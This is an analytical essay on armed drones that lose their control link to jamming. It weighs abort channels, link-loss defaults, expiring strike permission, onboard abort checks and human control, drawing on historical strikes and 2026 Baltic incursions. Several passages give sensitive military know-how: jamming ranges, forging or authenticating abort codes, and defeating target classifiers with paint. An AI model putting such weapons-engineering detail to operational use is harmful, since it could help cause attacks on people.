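Flying low weakens the abort channel as much as a strong jammer does. A drone that drops from 20 metres to 2 loses 20 dB, which would leave only 10 dB of the gain, and the abort channel would fail at 2.4 kilometres rather than 310 metres. Watling and Sylvia explain that a very strong signal can also saturate a receiver, so that it picks up nothing else. At 310 metres the jamming is a thousand times as strong as the operator's signal, and a cheap receiver might overload before its software has a usable signal to process.

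### Informed abort and blind recall

The main objection to such a channel is that an operator who can still send an abort order may not know that one is needed. A channel of 50 bits a second cannot carry live video, and without a picture the operator does not know that the targeted truck is an ambulance or that a family has walked up to it.

The objection applies to an informed abort, which an operator orders because of something visible at the target. It doesn't apply to a blind recall, in which someone withdraws the decision to attack and the operator can pass the order on without needing a picture from the drone.

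The abort channel makes a blind recall much more likely to get through. A 10-kilometre flight at 30 metres a second lasts about five and a half minutes. If a withdrawal is equally likely at any moment of the flight, the ordinary link in the example can deliver it half the time, and the abort channel about 97 percent of the time. This calculation does not estimate how often commanders withdraw an attack during the flight.

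An informed abort may also be possible, because the pilot can still receive video after the control link fails, as in the 10-kilometre example. The pilot can then see the target and send the order over the abort channel. A second drone watching from a distance could also provide the video, as one did at Borysivka.

Even with a picture, the pilot may see the useful details too late to abort. With the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example, a truck at 310 metres covers about six pixels and a standing adult is about two pixels tall, so the pilot could not tell an ambulance from an army truck. At 60 metres the truck covers about 32 pixels, which might be enough to tell them apart. By then, though, the abort channel has been silent for about eight seconds and the drone is two seconds from impact.

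The pilot of a fibre-optic drone still has a working link in those two seconds, but needs most of that time to notice the mistake and react. A better camera may therefore help more than a better link when the reason to abort is a misidentified target or a changed scene. An observer with a zoom lens might recognise the ambulance a minute before impact, when several of these links could still carry the order to abort.

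### Cost, detection and forged orders

A low-rate receiver does not have to be expensive. LoRa, a radio system widely used for sensors and meters, already spreads a slow signal over a wide band, and its chips are cheap. If an abort receiver added $20 to Jajcay's $500 sortie, the cost would rise by 4 percent. But a target lock makes up for its cost with extra hits, while an abort receiver produces none and adds another part that can break. An army would therefore have to want the ability to abort for its own sake to include one.

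Transmitting can expose drone operators to attack. Russian forces used AeroScope, a tracking system that the Chinese drone maker DJI built to protect sites such as government buildings, to locate Ukrainian drone operators and direct artillery at them, according to New America. An abort channel is much less risky because the drone only receives and the operator transmits for a second or so, if at all. Even the Zaporizhzhia drone, which flew in radio silence, could have carried a receiver without revealing itself.

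But this silence means that a drone receiving nothing cannot distinguish a jammed order from no order, so its link-loss default still matters.

The operator could also use the slow signal to avoid detection. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) describes reactive jammers, which save energy by transmitting only when they detect a signal. A weaker signal is harder for them to detect. But an operator who uses the full 30 dB to cut transmitter power to a thousandth gets no extra protection against jamming.

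Forgery may be a greater danger to the abort channel than jamming. If soldiers at the target could forge the abort order, they could send away every drone that came near, which would protect them better than any jammer.

A drone can recognise a real abort order if the order is a random number stored in the drone and at the operator's station before launch. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values and takes less than a second to send at 50 bits a second. An enemy who transmitted guesses continuously for ten minutes would have less than one chance in four million of guessing correctly. Recalling many drones at once is harder. A single shared number would recall them all quickly, but an enemy who captured one drone could learn the number from it. With a separate number for each drone, an operator would need about a minute to recall a hundred of them.

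Soldiers under attack would want a genuine abort order to get through. They block it because their jammers cover everything, or because they can't tell it from a steering command. If a channel carried only abort orders, they would have little reason to increase their jamming power to block it. But they would have to believe that the attacker never used it for steering, and in wartime they probably wouldn't.

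### Which weapons could keep a human abort

The case for a more resilient link is strongest for fibre-optic drones at the distances most units fly. A jammer at the target affects neither the pilot's commands nor the video, so both an informed abort and a blind recall remain possible almost until impact. However, the fibre can break, and its price and the weight of the spool limit how many such drones an army can use. Enemy forces can also find and kill the pilot, which Watling says happens to fibre-optic crews too.

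Blind recall is more useful for a drone like the Hornet, because a 200-kilometre flight at about 110 kilometres an hour lasts almost two hours, and a commander may learn a great deal in that time. The satellite link can carry a recall for most of the flight. A low-rate radio channel through a relay drone could serve as a backup, but over flat ground the relay would have to fly at about 1,500 metres to reach an attack drone at 100 metres. If the relay were 200 kilometres from the target and transmitted at the same power as the jammer, the channel would fail about 6 kilometres from the jammer, a little over three minutes before impact. Most withdrawn orders could still be recalled before then, but the channel would be lost too early to abort a strike because of something the camera might show in the dive.

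An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone falls in between. If it approaches reasonably high and faces only a portable jammer, a low-rate receiver could keep blind recall available for nearly the whole flight. With an observation drone overhead, the receiver could also allow some informed aborts. The advantage shrinks quickly against a powerful truck-mounted jammer, and a drone that approaches behind a hill without a relay receives no order.

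## What a weapon should do when its link is lost

The people who build or launch a drone choose in advance what it does when it loses its link. They can set it to stop itself when the operator's signal disappears. Premise 4, that nobody can stop a weapon that has no link, is therefore true only of recall, which needs a message from outside. Whether a jammed attack goes ahead depends on the link-loss default as well as on the jammer.

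Some drones let the operator choose how they respond to a lost link. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the manual for a tactical drone, describes such a setting for the telemetry link. Unless the operator changes it, the drone continues its mission. This risks little more than the aircraft if the drone is taking photographs, but if it were diving at a truck, nobody could call off the attack.

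### Continue, stop, wait or check

Continuing the attack is the simplest default for a drone with a target lock. The Bumblebee strike and the drones that El HuffPost describes suggest that this default is common in Ukraine. The attack then goes ahead even if it is a mistake.

Stopping is difficult because the drone is in the air with explosive on board. It can turn away and crash somewhere else, disarm its warhead or blow itself up in midair. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of recommendations for engineers, advises that a self-destructing weapon should not damage other unmanned systems or leave unexploded ordnance. A drone that disarms its warhead and crashes still leaves explosive on the ground, where someone may find it.

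A stop can also come too late. Suppose a drone can accelerate sideways at twice the acceleration due to gravity. If it starts to turn two seconds before impact, it misses its target by almost 40 metres. If it starts one second before, it misses by about 10 metres, which may still be close enough to kill. In the last second, disarming the warhead would do more good than turning.

A civilian drone that loses its signal may hover, land or return to its starting point, depending on its settings, according to Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft procedure for a delivery drone, has the aircraft fly home after 45 seconds without contact. Lamprecht warns that the return flight could still injure people, because no pilot controls it. An armed drone on its way home is more dangerous, and the US Department of Defense lists the return of an unsafe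 system to base among its safety concerns.

Most FPV drones could not return automatically anyway. An automatic return relies on satellite navigation and a compass, according to Monitor.hr, and Jajcay's drones had neither.

The benefit of waiting depends on where the jammer is. Militarnyi's *Vyriy Drone Company Integrates Cruise Control Mode into UAVs* describes a cruise control like VGI-9's for use while the pilot is out of contact. It works well for a jammed strip on the way to the target, because the drone comes out on the other side and the pilot takes over again. If the jammer is at the target, the drone has to turn back to regain contact. The pilot can then look at the scene and decide again whether to strike, but the drone will lose its link at about the same place on the next approach, so the pilot still has no control during the terminal phase.

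The remaining option is to continue only while certain conditions hold. The Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile in service since 2003, attacks fixed targets such as bunkers. Near the end of its flight, it compares an infrared picture of the target with a stored one. If it can't find a match and a miss could do serious harm nearby, it can fly on to a crash point that planners chose before launch. Onboard abort logic is therefore at least two decades old. But the Storm Shadow's version relies on planners preparing a picture of the target and considering its surroundings in advance, which they can do for a bunker but not for a truck that keeps moving.

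Conditions can also limit where a weapon may attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target within a map drawn by a person. A drone can check such a boundary without a link if it knows its own position. A time limit is even easier to check because the drone needs only a clock.

The US Department of Defense recommends "deterministic checkpoints" for software whose behaviour is hard to predict. At each checkpoint, an operator or a simple program reviews what the complex software plans to do and can block it. Engineers can test the simple program thoroughly because it always responds the same way to the same input. If the link is lost, only the program can do the review. It can reliably enforce limits such as "not outside this square" or "not after six o'clock". But to enforce "not if civilians are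 nearby", it would have to rely on the complex software it is meant to check to find the civilians.

### When silence means yes and when it means no

A weapon can be set to attack unless an operator tells it to stop, or to attack only while an operator keeps renewing its permission. Both arrangements give the operator the same control while the link works. If the link fails, the first allows the attack to continue and the second stops it.

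If the attacker's safety rule makes a drone abort when it loses its link, soldiers can defend themselves by jamming it, without having to hit it, hide from it or forge an order. Many of them already carry jammers, so they need no extra equipment. If the drone is instead set to continue, jamming no longer prevents the attack, but it does prevent the operator from calling it off.

In that case a jammer can harm the people carrying it. In Jajcay's account, troops jammed any drone they heard. If a Ukrainian pilot had locked on to those troops by mistake, their jammer would have blocked the abort order that could have saved them. Detecting the jamming would not help, because the drone still could not determine whether an abort order had been sent.

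One compromise is to make permission to attack expire after a set time. The operator's station sends a short renewal every second or so, and each renewal permits the attack for a fixed period, say 15 seconds. If the period runs out before impact, the drone stops the attack. The US Department of Defense suggests considering a "time of validity" for all safety-significant commands. It also recommends that an unmanned system revert to a safe state after losing communication for a preset time.

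An engineer could follow that advice and still build a drone that finishes its attack. The guide gives "weapons armed" as an example of a state that is unsafe in storage but safe, "except to the enemy", when engaging a target.

With a true expiry rule, the expiry period limits how long the no-abort interval can last. It also determines how far from the target the enemy must break the link to stop the attack. The table assumes that the drone flies in a straight line at 30 metres a second and receives renewals until the link fails.

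| Permission lasts | Distance flown in that time | Link fails 300 m from target | Link fails 1 km from target | Link fails 5 km from target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 15 seconds | 450 m | Attacks | Stops | Stops |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | Attacks | Attacks | Stops |
| 180 seconds | 5.4 km | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

A 15-second permission would get the drone past a portable jammer with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, but not past one that cuts the link at 5 kilometres, as the equal-power jammer does in the earlier example. Sending the renewals over the low-rate abort channel would get the drone past that jammer too, since the channel lasts until about 10 seconds before impact. To stop the attack, the enemy would then need a more powerful jammer. One with ten times the power would cut off the channel 30 seconds before impact.

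Expiring permission, unlike a camera, lets a commander call off an attack even when the enemy is jamming the drone. The operator's station stops sending renewals, and the drone ends its attack within 15 seconds. Only a drone already less than 15 seconds from impact would carry on. If planners know before launch when a ceasefire will begin, they can set the permission to expire then, and the drone will end its attack without needing a link.

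The arrangement also puts the operator at greater risk, because continuing the attack requires regular renewals, which give the enemy many more chances to find the transmitter than a single abort order would. For a Hornet on a two-hour flight, a renewal every few minutes might be enough until the final approach, but a drone ten seconds from its target needs a much more recent one to show that the operator still approves the strike.

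### The three defaults over a hundred strikes

An invented example shows how the defaults affect the number of attacks. Of 100 strikes, 70 lose their link before impact. Three percent of all strikes should be aborted because the operator misidentified the target, the scene changed or someone withdrew the decision to strike. If the same share applies to the 70 jammed strikes, they include an average of 67.9 proper attacks and 2.1 wrongful ones.

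Suppose the onboard check stops 60 percent of the wrongful attacks and mistakenly stops 5 percent of the proper ones. It then lets through about 64.5 of the 67.9 proper attacks and 0.84 of the 2.1 wrongful ones.

| Default after link loss | Proper attacks that go ahead | Wrongful attacks that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 67.9 | 2.1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Continue only if an onboard check passes | 64.5 | 0.8 |

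These are attacks that go ahead, whether or not they hit the target. A pilot using The Fourth Law's guidance module told RBC-Ukraine that about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

Always stopping gives up about 32 proper attacks for every wrongful one it prevents. The onboard check gives up 3.4 proper attacks and prevents about 1.3 wrongful ones, so the price is 2.7 proper attacks for each wrongful one:

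proper attacks lost per wrongful attack prevented = (false-stop rate × proper share) / (catch rate × wrongful share) = (0.05 × 0.97) / (0.60 × 0.03) ≈ 2.7

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Proper attacks lost | Wrongful attacks prevented | Lost per one prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 35 strikes lose the link instead of 70 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
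| Check catches 90% of wrongful attacks | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Check wrongly stops 1% of proper attacks | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Check wrongly stops 20% of proper attacks | 13.6 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 1% of strikes deserve an abort | 3.5 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| 10% of strikes deserve an abort | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The number of proper attacks stopped for each wrongful one prevented depends mainly on the share of strikes that should be aborted and the rate of false stops. The number of lost links changes the totals but not this ratio. A better catch rate has a limited effect, since even a check that caught every wrongful attack would lower the ratio only from 2.7 to 1.6. Proper attacks are so much more common than wrongful ones that a small rate of false stops outweighs a large improvement in catching mistakes.

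A developer can measure false stops on a test range, but the share of strikes that should be aborted is much harder to measure, because an army would have to investigate its own attacks honestly and count those it should have called off. That share probably also varies widely, from very low for a radar on a hill to much higher for trucks on a road that civilians use.

Jammed strikes may not be typical either. A jammer near the target suggests that soldiers are there, so jammed strikes might be less likely than others to be attacks on civilians. But the jammer may belong to the attacker's own side, and its presence doesn't show whether someone has withdrawn the order.

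The figure of 70 lost links also depends on the default. If an army set its drones to stop when they lost their link, every jammer would protect the enemy from them, and the enemy would have good reason to buy more. If 95 links were lost instead of 70, at most five of the 100 strikes could go ahead. If the drones were set to continue, jamming would do little against them, although the enemy would presumably keep its jammers on to stop drones without a target lock. Assuming a fixed rate of link loss therefore makes the stop default look better than it would be after the enemy adapted.

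### A module with both homing and an abort function

The numbers for the onboard check are assumptions, and it is hard to find an attack drone whose maker describes such a check in detail. The "last mile" module from TAF Drones looks like a candidate because the company advertises both automatic homing after link loss and an abort function.

The Kyiv Post quotes the company's description of the homing: "Alone. Without you. No escape options for the enemy." According to Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched*, the abort function helps provide "full control even in the most difficult combat conditions". Khomenko and Frolova, in *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System That Locks Onto Targets*, call the abort function an "option". None of the three accounts explains whether it works without a link.

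There are two plausible readings. The pilot may be able to cancel the automatic attack by radio, as the test pilot did with Underdog. In that case the function would stop working when the radio link is lost, which is the situation customers buy the module for. Alternatively, the software may break off the attack by itself, for example when it loses sight of the target or the match becomes doubtful after the target passes behind trees.

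The words "option" and "full control" suggest a choice by the pilot, which makes the radio command somewhat more likely. The advertised claim that the enemy cannot escape also fits badly with software that breaks off an attack by itself. But these are short news items based on company publicity, so their wording is weak evidence about the design. Someone could settle the matter by locking the drone on to a target on a range, switching off the transmitter and then covering the target to see whether the drone breaks off.

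An analysis of loitering munitions published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) found uncertainty about how precisely operators can control specific targeting decisions. Most manufacturers said that an operator controls the use of force, but some also hinted that their weapons might be able to attack without human intervention. A buyer who wants an abort function that still works under jamming would have to ask what triggers it.

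### What the onboard check cannot know

No onboard check can detect that a commander has called off a strike. If the commander learns that the target building is a hospital, the drone's camera may still show the same walls as before. A time limit on the permission to strike helps only if someone set it before launch or has been renewing the permission.

Software is also bad at correcting a person's mistaken choice of target. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and marks it, the tracker compares each new image with the marked object, finds a close match and keeps following it. A separate classifier could detect the error, but only if its developers had trained it to distinguish ambulances from other trucks. They would also have to decide how high the classifier's confidence must be before the software overrides the pilot.

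The onboard check is most likely to work when something visible changes after the target is selected, but it still has to recognise the change. An engineer told RBC-Ukraine that reliable automatic targeting is "extremely difficult", especially when the software has to recognise soldiers on foot without advanced optics. The Fourth Law's module has an enhanced mode for armoured vehicles, so it seems to recognise tanks best. A check that protects bystanders has to find people, and it can't detect those inside a truck or a house.

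Training data may make this worse. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software can capture fixed targets in an emergency without its operator. The maker advertises that the software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of video, although the developers probably chose the frames with care. Combat footage also mostly shows targets that crews decided to attack. It rarely shows scenes in which a crew should have stopped, so software trained on it has few examples of what it is supposed to catch.

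Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers toward a match, but doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does. An operator who sees men climb out of a vehicle with their hands raised knows they are surrendering, but the software would need a rule or enough examples to recognize this.

These limits make the 60 percent catch rate look optimistic. Suppose misidentified targets, changed scenes and withdrawn decisions each account for a third of the 2.1 wrongful attacks, or 0.7 each. The check can't catch the withdrawn decisions, so it would have to catch 90 percent of the others to reach 60 percent overall. If it can't catch the pilot's misidentified targets either, it catches a third of the wrongful attacks at most, and at least 1.4 go ahead instead of 0.8.

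The enemy can also exploit the check. Russian crews have already painted stripes on vehicles to confuse classifiers. If a drone breaks off its attack whenever a match is doubtful, paint that creates doubt protects the vehicle. A stricter check stops more wrongful attacks but makes this defence easier, and an army that loses too many legitimate attacks this way will be tempted to loosen the check.

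### Whether a rule set before launch is human control

People write the rules for onboard abort logic, and a pilot or commander may choose its settings before launch. It is disputed whether this gives them control over the attack at impact, when they can no longer intervene.

A rule set before launch can arguably keep a weapon under human control, because exercising judgement is different from having access to the weapon at the last minute. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgement, while "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. A rule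 set before launch gives people indirect control.

A US Department of Defense guide recommends that weapons fire only with the consent of a human or of a "control entity", which can be software, under criteria that an operator has established or verified. An officer who spends an hour working out when a drone should break off may well exercise more judgement than a pilot who has two seconds to react to a blurred picture.

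The opposing argument is that control means being able to change the outcome when the facts change. Reasons to abort often come from situations that a rule does not cover because its writers did not foresee them. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her company uses "man-in-the-loop" designs, in which a person takes part in the critical decision, and "man-on-the-loop" designs, in which a person monitors the weapon and can intervene. In both, a person can respond to new facts only while the link works.

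The US guide supports this side too, since it recommends that a human operator always be able to revoke authority delegated to AI. It is less firm about aborting a mission, recommending that operators be able to do so "if appropriate and feasible". Without a link, an operator cannot revoke the AI's authority by radio.

A rule set before launch gives people real control over which kinds of attack a weapon may finish. Their control over the particular attack is much weaker, and it weakens further as time passes and as more things can change around the target. If a pilot locks on to a tank in an empty field and loses the link ten seconds before impact, the rule applies to almost the same situation the pilot last saw. But the person who set the rule knows very little about the attack it will permit when a drone flies for two hours without contact and then searches a busy road.

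Expiring permission gives the operator some control both before and during the flight. The operator sets the rule in advance and can still withdraw permission until the last few seconds by not renewing it. However, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can also make the permission expire by blocking renewals.

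## How much the chance to abort is worth

Onboard checks and expiring permission prevent some attacks that an army wanted to make. Whether they are worth that loss depends on how long a weapon would otherwise fly after it could no longer be recalled, and on what a person could have noticed and stopped in that time.

### Seconds to impact

The "last mile" module from TAF Drones can lock on while the drone flies at up to 120 kilometres an hour, the Kyiv Post reports. At that speed a drone covers 33 metres a second. If it locks on from 150 metres away, the company's limit for moving targets, and the link fails at that moment, the no-abort interval is 4.5 seconds. If it locks on from 2 kilometres, the longest range in the CSIS study, the interval is one minute.

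The pilot could not have used all of this time even with a perfect link. Drivers usually need around a second and a half to react to something unexpected, and a drone pilot is watching a much poorer picture. The drone then needs about two seconds to turn far enough to miss by 40 metres, and a slow link like the one CSIS describes can add as much as three more. A reason to abort therefore has to be visible at least 3.5 to 6.5 seconds before impact.

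| Distance from target when the link fails | Time to impact | Time in which the pilot could have spotted a reason and still aborted | Distance a person walks before impact | Distance a car covers at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 m | 4.5 seconds | 1 second at most | 6 m | 60 m |
| 500 m | 15 seconds | About 10 seconds | 21 m | 210 m |
| 1 km | 30 seconds | About 25 seconds | 42 m | 420 m |
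| 2 km | 60 seconds | About 55 seconds | 84 m | 830 m |

Losing control of the drone 150 metres from the truck makes almost no difference, because anyone who will be beside the truck at impact is already within a few steps of it, and it is nearly too late to turn the drone. If the pilot loses control at 2 kilometres, a family could leave a house 80 metres from the truck and reach the truck before the drone does, and the pilot could not abort the strike.

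A longer lock range therefore makes it easier to attack through jamming but can leave more time in which nobody can stop the attack. This no-abort interval starts when the link fails, which may be well after the lock. If a portable jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target, the interval is nine seconds whether the pilot locked on at 500 metres or at 2 kilometres. The longer range matters if the jammer cuts the link at 1 kilometre. A drone that can lock on only at 500 metres then loses its link before it can lock on, while one with a longer range can still attack, and nobody can stop it for the last 30 seconds.

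### The train at Grdelica

Measurements of how quickly drone pilots notice a civilian and turn away are hard to find. The best available evidence comes from an accident in which the person controlling the weapon had a live picture. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing it. The first bomb cut a carriage in half, the second hit the train again, and at least ten people died.

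General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot was staring at his aim point on a screen about five inches wide when the train appeared with "less than a second to go". By then, Clark said, the bomb was locked on and the pilot "couldn't dump" it. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the strike, argued that NATO's video made events look faster than they were and that the crew had considerably more time.

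A committee reviewed both accounts for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It concluded that even by Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds. CBS News reported that the committee did not interview anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing.

Nobody could have saved the train once it was visible if Clark was right, but if Wenz was right, the crew had more than the 3.5 seconds in which an alert pilot might turn a small drone away. A heavy bomb takes longer to divert, however. The committee noted that the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout. Someone concentrating on an aim point can easily miss a train coming in from the side, so software that takes over the aiming could make a useful abort more likely, as long as the link holds.

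By Clark's account, the pilot realised that he had hit a train, circled back and aimed the second bomb at the other end of the bridge, so lack of reaction time does not explain the second attack. Smoke and cloud hid that the train had slid forward. The committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, but it recommended no investigation of either attack. The crew could have avoided hitting the train again by not dropping the second bomb, which would have required neither a link nor quick reactions.

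### Steering a weapon away

Air forces sometimes divert a weapon after release, which American crews call "shift cold". A laser-guided bomb or missile flies toward a spot of laser light, so the crew can divert it by moving the spot. Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a strike on an enemy leader who is alone when the pilot releases the weapon. A drone's camera then shows civilians entering the area, and the pilot guides the weapon to a place where it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

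The crew has from under 30 seconds to a little over a minute to divert a weapon in flight, depending on the weapon and the distance. A longer flight gives the crew more time to react, but civilians also have longer to walk into the target area. The crew needs clear live video and a safe place for the weapon to land. Planners can pick that place beforehand if they have the time and the intelligence, which they often lack when a target appears suddenly. Someone with the authority to decide also has to know how important the target is. Crews usually can't divert bombs that use satellite navigation to reach a programmed point.

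American crews and their partners used the technique in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, but the US military's manual on close air support calls it "a procedure of last resort" for "rare cases". Under the manual, planners should not present it to decision makers as a way to reduce harm to civilians.

FPV drones avoid some of the difficulty. To spare people, a 2,000-pound bomb has to land far away from them, while a drone with 1.5 kilograms of explosive can land much closer. But the planning rule is just as sensible for drones, because a crew that counts on a last look may launch on weaker evidence than a crew that knows it cannot change its mind. If jamming then takes away the last look, the attack goes ahead on evidence that the crew might not have thought sufficient. Crews that expect to lose the link can partly compensate by checking the target more carefully before they lock on.

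The wave-off on loitering munitions works the same way, but with a radio command instead of a laser. According to the reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade*, an operator can cancel a Switchblade's attack until a few seconds before impact, which roughly matches the maker's claim. So even a weapon designed for recall, with its link intact, has a no-abort interval of a few seconds, about the same as for an FPV drone that loses its link at 150 metres.

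An operator may also be more willing to abort over a mere doubt if the weapon can attack again, as the Switchblade's maker says it can. An FPV drone that turns away may not have enough battery for another approach.

### How often crews abort

Armed forces rarely publish figures on aborted attacks. By one account, operators in Afghanistan waved off Switchblades more than a dozen times to avoid killing civilians, and American forces deployed more than 4,000 of the weapons there. A dozen wave-offs would be 0.3 percent of launches if they had launched all 4,000, and 3 percent if they had launched only 400. The 3 percent figure matches the share used in the earlier invented example of 100 strikes.

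The figure of a dozen also doesn't show how many attacks deserved an abort, because it leaves out attacks that crews called off for other reasons and mistakes that nobody noticed in time. The "rare cases" in the American manual have the same problem. Crews may seldom divert a bomb either because they seldom need to or because they seldom can.

### Tactical and political recall

In a tactical recall, the crew or its commander cancels an attack because of something at or near the target. In a political recall, a government cancels the attack, perhaps because it has agreed to a ceasefire or fears that the attack will widen the war. Nobody needs to see the target to order a political recall, so it is a blind recall.

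Decisions that pass through a chain of command take much longer than a pilot's reaction. Two days after the Grdelica strike, NATO aircraft bombed a convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo that included refugees, killing about 70 to 75 people. According to the ICTY committee, someone expressed doubt at about 12:40 that Serb forces would travel in a convoy of that size. The order to suspend the attacks seems to have come about 20 minutes later, at around 13:00. It stopped further bombing rather than a bomb already in the air.

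A no-abort interval of 15 seconds makes little difference to decisions made over several minutes. Stars and Stripes (2026) describes a US training exercise in which simulated Switchblades often reached their targets within about 15 minutes. If they were flying for all of that time, the last 15 seconds were less than 2 percent of the flight. A commander who changed his mind at a random moment during the flight could almost always have aborted the strike, provided the link worked until those last 15 seconds.

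A government that orders an immediate halt has to worry about every weapon already in the air. The average number beyond recall is the launch rate multiplied by the time each weapon spends beyond recall. Suppose Ukraine launched seven million FPV drones a year, as many as the founder of The Fourth Law expects it to make, and each spent 15 seconds beyond recall. On average, about three would be beyond recall at any moment.

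The result is very different for long-range drones. Ukraine sent about 2,500 of them at targets on the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in March 2026, according to Finnish military figures in Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. If each flew 1,000 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour with no communication link, an average of about 120 would have been in the air and impossible to recall at any moment, and far more during a mass attack. It is unclear how many of the drones could receive orders, so the actual number may have been much lower.

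The whole difference arises because each long-range drone in this example flies for eight hours and 20 minutes. A government that knows a ceasefire will begin at midnight can stop launching drones at 3:40 in the afternoon. If it agrees to the midnight ceasefire only at ten in the evening, drones already in the air will keep hitting their targets into the next morning.

### Drones in the wrong country

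A long-range drone can also create a crisis by leaving its route. Drones that Ukraine launched at Russia's Baltic ports did this repeatedly in 2026. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three cases within about 48 hours in March. One drone came down in Lithuania after flying over Belarus, and another exploded in Latvia. The third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, but injured nobody. A few days later, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

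The incursions continued into the winter. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one November night. NATO scrambled jets, and authorities in all three Baltic states briefly told people to seek shelter. On 27 November another drone crossed into Latvia, whose military did not identify its origin, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026).

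Estonia has published the fullest count. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), defence minister Martin Herem said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days and that six had fallen on Estonian territory. Most stayed for only minutes. Ukraine launched thousands of drones at nearby Russian targets over the same period. Thirty-nine is 1.6 percent of the 2,500 from that single week in March, so the share for the whole period is lower.

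#### What sent them off course

Officials and analysts told Military Times that Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation was a likely cause. Small navigation errors also grow over a flight of up to 1,000 kilometres. Herem was more cautious, listing human and technical errors in setting the route as possible causes alongside Russian air defences, including electronic interference. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November.

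Ukrainian officials accuse Russia of redirecting the drones on purpose, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. This is possible, but jamming meant only to protect a port could cause the same crashes, and Western officials described the March cases as accidents.

These drones probably failed at navigation, which is a different problem from a jammed control link. Operators with a working control link might still have stopped some of them. Latvian radar detected the drone that exploded in the Krāslava region about ten minutes before impact. That is enough time for an abort order, but Latvian officers would have needed to reach the right Ukrainian unit at once, and the unit would have needed a link to the drone.

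An onboard rule against leaving a set corridor would not reliably help, because a drone with a spoofed position may calculate that it is still inside. A timer that disarms the warhead after the planned arrival time doesn't depend on position, but it cannot help if the drone crashes before then.

#### What the crashes led to

The consequences so far have been mainly political. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Rezekne, Latvia. The incident exposed disputes over security within the governing coalition, and Prime Minister Evika Silina announced on 14 May that she would resign. Five days later a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Lithuania then moved its president and prime minister to bunkers after an alert about a drone from Belarus, according to Antena 3's *Drona ucraineană doborâtă de un pilot român arată o nouă problemă*.

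A stray drone can give one state a pretext to threaten another that had no part in launching it, as Russia did with Latvia after the incidents. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without offering evidence, that Ukrainian drones were using Latvian territory to target Russia and that Ukrainian drone troops were already stationed at Latvian bases. It added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known.

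None of this led to fighting between Russia and NATO, probably in part because the drones came from a friendly country, which apologised, and Baltic officials mostly blamed Russia. Hostile states have less reason to accept each other's explanations. When about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Poland's prime minister called it a large-scale provocation, while Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course.

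A government that can recall a stray drone can show good faith by doing so. But once others know it has this ability, it could have more trouble convincing them that a crash was an accident.

An Estonian colonel quoted by Forsal said that Estonia had advised Ukraine to prevent incursions before launch by planning attack routes that avoid Estonian airspace. He warned that this could not rule out every incursion, and the drones that arrived in November suggest he was right, whether or not Ukraine followed the advice.

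### The comparison with artillery

Nobody can recall an artillery shell, which takes about a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away. Crews also cannot call off many missiles and bombs, whatever they learn after launch. Judged by time alone, losing the chance to abort a drone strike is nothing new for most target locks. A drone that locks on at 2 kilometres also flies for about a minute with no chance to abort, and its pilot has at least seen the target on camera shortly before.

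An army that refuses to send a drone that will attack without a link may instead fire several shells at the truck, each with more explosive than an FPV drone carries. Nobody can call off the shells either, and unguided ones are more likely to hit something else. A rule that required the ability to abort for drones but not for artillery could therefore leave civilians worse off.

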